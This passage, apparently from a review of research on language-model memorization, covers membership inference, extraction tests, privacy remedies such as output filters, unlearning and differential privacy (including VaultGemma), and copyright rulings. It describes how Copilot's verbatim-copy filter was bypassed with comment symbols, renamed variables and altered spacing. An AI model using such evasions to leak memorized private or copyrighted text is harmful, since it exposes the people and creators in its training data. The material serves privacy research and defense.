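Membership inference should in principle be easier than extraction, since the attacker only has to decide whether a given text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, again including Lee and Choquette-Choo, tested one of the strongest known methods in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attacker trains 128 reference models on different random halves of a dataset, then checks whether the target model's loss on a text looks more like that of the reference models trained on the text or that of the others.

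The team trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters. They measured an attack's success by the chance that it scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models that made a single pass through a typical amount of data, the results ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. A second pass made the attack easier. For one small model, the result rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

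Poor membership inference results like these are not good evidence that a model is safe from extraction. They are averages over ordinary texts, while extraction depends on the few texts that a model has learned unusually well. The team found no correlation between how easily they could tell whether a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

### Does exact matching miss too much?

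In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argued that comparing wording misses much of the training data that models reproduce. They studied the data that developers use after pretraining to improve skills such as mathematics. This data can be commercially valuable. In one case, the open model OLMo 2 produced a training exercise with the same question and answer but different wrong options. A standard character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9. An embedding model, which compares meaning, gave 0.99.

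The team estimated that comparing characters undercounts this kind of extraction by a factor of at least ten. For a developer worried about competitors copying its exercises, comparing meaning is probably better. But a match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization, because a model that has learned what such exercises look like may write a similar one without storing the original. The researchers also chose their cutoff for a match by judging examples themselves.

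### A stricter definition

The 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues deals with this problem by requiring a comparison with similar text that the model could not have memorized. One experiment used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training period and 5,000 from after it. The largest model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, which supports the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used.

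To judge a single passage, the researchers rank its probability against those of N comparison passages:

p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If a passage beats all 999 comparison passages, p is 1/1,000. A test that flags only passages with p at or below that level will wrongly flag, on average, at most one in 1,000 new passages. This guarantee depends on a fair comparison, which is sometimes impossible. For example, old Sherlock Holmes stories can't be compared with new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle because he is dead.

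For books, the team compared each title with a later one by the same author. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model was so unlikely to produce some of those passages that extracting one could take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could almost certainly extract it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance of success required, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3 percent.

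The *Harry Potter* result easily meets this stricter standard. Even a passage at the 2025 study's minimum probability of 0.1 percent has a 95 percent chance of being extracted within about 3,000 attempts.

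## What privacy remedies can and cannot promise

An extraction test can prove that a model leaks training text but not that it is safe, because someone may later find a better attack. To promise privacy, a developer needs a remedy that holds against future attacks and has to know which information is private. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual remedies fail largely because it is hard to know which information is private.

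### Secrets that several people repeat

Brown and colleagues drew on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people violate privacy when they take information out of the context in which others shared it. Whether sharing is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and what rules apply. A crisis counselor may tell emergency services, but not a neighbor, that a client is in danger.

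In one of their examples, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie in a separate chat. Suppose a company wants to train a model on these messages without using Alice's secret. Deleting names and phone numbers doesn't remove the story. If the company deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question about custody still reveals the divorce. Even if it deletes their whole conversation, the secret remains in Bob's message to Charlie, in a chat Alice wasn't part of.

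Deduplication doesn't solve this problem, because people rarely repeat a secret in the same words. A secret can also be harmful to reveal even when many people share it. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything.

Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. Much of the web doesn't qualify, since it includes leaked emails and posts meant only for friends. Asking for consent doesn't help much, because one person can't consent on another's behalf. The researchers saw promise in personalizing a model with someone's private text if only that person uses the model.

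The researchers' criticism of the remedies is convincing, but their own proposal is hard to carry out. To decide whether a web page was meant for everyone, a developer needs the same knowledge of context that they say software lacks. They acknowledge that such text is hard to separate out, and that imperfect protection is better than none.

### Output filters

A developer can also let a model memorize text and block the copies as the model writes them. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered a filter that blocked suggestions if roughly 150 characters matched public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr, Lee, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022) tested the filter on a well-known function from the video game Quake.

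When the researchers gave Copilot the start of the function, the filter stopped it from continuing. When they put a comment symbol before each line or gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function in the same style and the filter didn't block it. Even without these changes to the prompt, Copilot's output passed the filter when it had different capitalization or spacing or contained small errors.

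GitHub kept the details of its filter secret, so the team built a stricter one, called MemFree, and tested it on GPT-Neo models. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model must pick a different token. MemFree keeps these sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. The team stored only repeated sequences, which kept the table for the 800-gigabyte Pile to 1.6 gigabytes.

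The MemFree filter made the output much less similar to the training text, but some passages remained almost identical. A model could write "&" instead of "and", or misspell a word, and then continue copying. Even without a filter, counting close variants as well as exact copies as much as doubled the measured memorization rate. That figure is rough because the researchers set the cutoff for a close variant by looking at examples.

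A filter such as Copilot's, like the 50-token rule, misses text as short as a phone number. A filter that blocked much shorter matches would also block many ordinary phrases. Exact copying is also an imperfect guide to privacy. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* describes experiments with invented biographies in which models that had memorized the text better did not necessarily reveal more of it in conversation.

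### Adding and removing personal data

Removing personal data and retraining the model may not be safer than filtering, because one person's data can affect what a model reveals about others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), including Lee and Choquette-Choo, found this effect in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*.

For the main experiments, the team inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address exactly once. They finetuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on that text, then gave each checkpoint 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched the output for the addresses.

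Some addresses became extractable only well after the model had trained on them. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. Later text containing similar names usually triggered it. When the researchers deleted the later text that overlapped with the names in 177 such addresses and retrained the model, all but 10 stopped appearing. A model that passes a privacy test may therefore fail it after further training on someone else's data.

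Adding data had a similar effect. The team trained ten models, the first on 10 percent of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another 10 percent of the total. With random sampling, the model trained on all the addresses revealed about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first 10 percent as the model trained only on those.

The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, retrained on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer addresses, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The original model had predicted the newly exposed addresses unusually well, so they were probably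 already close to being extractable.

The experiments covered only email addresses and fairly small finetuned models, so the figures may not apply to commercial chatbots. The removal result is still worrying because retraining without the data is the most thorough form of removal. A developer who removes one person's data on request should test again for leaks of everyone else's.

### Removal and suppression

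Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper, Lee, Choquette-Choo, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann and others argued that the term covers two different goals. These are removal, which ends the influence of certain training data on the model's parameters, and suppression, which keeps certain content out of the model's output.

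Removing information from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. Suppose a developer deletes someone's medical records and retrains the model. A user who enters that person's age and address may still get a correct guess about their health, because the model has learned from the records of similar people. A model can also generate a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other numbers. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw Mickey Mouse because its data included personal photographs that show the character.

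Suppression leaves the information in the model, where a new prompt may bring it out. A filter may need a list of the details to block, in which case the developer would have to keep the data that someone asked them to delete.

The right goal depends on the complaint. Removal may be enough for someone who objects that a company used their data without consent, but someone worried about strangers learning their address needs suppression. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but how far this right applies to trained models is still disputed. Removal also requires difficult decisions about scope, such as whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers a photograph in which they appear in the background.

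Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They advise policymakers to treat it as a best effort and to decide how much effort is reasonable.

### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the trained model. Unlike the other remedies, it holds against every possible attack. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record, A a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if it always satisfies

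Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose training without a certain record has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that reveals a certain secret. If ε is 2, including the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 percent, because e² is about 7.4.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how a model learns from each batch of examples. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. Private training adds two steps. The software first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example can have an unusually large effect. It then adds enough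 random noise to mask the contribution of any single example:

average gradient = (sum of clipped gradients + random noise of scale σC) / B,

where B is the number of examples in the batch and σ sets the amount of noise. In a larger batch, the noise is smaller relative to what the examples have in common. This is why private training needs enormous batches and a great deal of computing power.

### VaultGemma

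When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), which Choquette-Choo co-wrote, describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences. The privacy unit, or "record" in the definition, was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. ε was at most 2 and δ at most about one in nine billion.

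The team tested for discoverable extraction by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copies, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1, below both Gemma 3 (61.0) and GPT-2 (47.9). Gemma 3 was also trained with newer methods, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

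Private training can also make a model's output less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on Wikipedia articles, prompted it to write articles on the same topics and used software to check its claims. For topics in AI, an average of 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary finetuning, 33.8 percent with ε at 16 and 31.6 percent with ε at 8. Only the drop at 8 was statistically significant. VaultGemma was also less accurate than comparable Gemma models. A fact has to appear several times in the training data for a privately trained model to learn it, and the researchers found that such models often generated false claims instead of leaving the fact out.

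The guarantee is also narrower than the finding of no memorization may suggest. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explained that the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. For k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With three copies and ε at 2, that factor is about 403, so the guarantee no longer rules out an increase from a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret to certainty. Deduplication would help with repeated documents, but not with a fact like Alice's divorce that appears in different documents.

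In a workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested VaultGemma on the kind of text that the guarantee protects least, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Diwan and colleagues argued that Google's sample probably consisted of passages that occur only once, which models rarely memorize anyway.

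This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers single sequences. It also doesn't prove that VaultGemma memorized the passages. The researchers had no access to its training data and did not try comparable text from outside it, so some of the completions may be ordinary prediction. But their criticism of Google's test is fair. The test could detect copying by other Gemma models, but its sample had little repeated text, so it is weak evidence about text that occurs many times.

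### Copyright and copies inside models

For copyright, a central question is whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. Lee has worked on such questions with Cooper and Grimmelmann since at least 2023, when they helped organize the first GenLaw workshop for machine learning researchers and legal scholars. Their paper *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes generative AI as a supply chain that runs from creative works to datasets, trained models and outputs. The summary in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that companies and users make choices with copyright consequences throughout this chain. A company that collects books, another that trains a model on them and a user who asks the model for a chapter may each raise a different legal question.

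In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) said that a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. They argued that such a model is a "copy" under US copyright law, even before anyone prompts it. They took no position on whether the copy is illegal.

When Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter*, nearly all the text must have come from the model, because the prompts contained almost none of the book. Others hold that such copying happens only when a user writes the right prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick contains the day's *New York Times* if you measure it in exactly the right way. But unlike the *Harry Potter* prompts, the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole text.

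A company might also defend itself by retraining its model without the disputed work and showing that the new model still produces similar text. Bogen and colleagues rejected this defense because other copies of the work, or works based on it, may remain in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and their co-authors ran into the same problem in their deletion experiments.

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) warned against treating models as stores of personal records. Stout argued that parameters encode probabilities, that memorization is rare and mostly affects repeated text, and that privacy law should focus on what models disclose. As evidence, Stout cited the GPT-2 attack, whose 604 confirmed memorized passages amount to about 0.1 percent of the 600,000 outputs. That figure is a minimum, because the researchers checked only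 1,800 outputs.

Stout is right that a model isn't a database, and Bogen and colleagues agree that nobody can find a training example in the parameters and delete it like a database record. But a model can still contain a copy of a book, and a low average rate of memorization doesn't protect someone whose phone number it has memorized.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images on this point in its case against Stability AI. It held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of its training pictures because it did not store or reproduce them. A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics. The two courts applied different national laws and had different evidence,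 since the Munich court had seen the models produce the lyrics in response to simple prompts.
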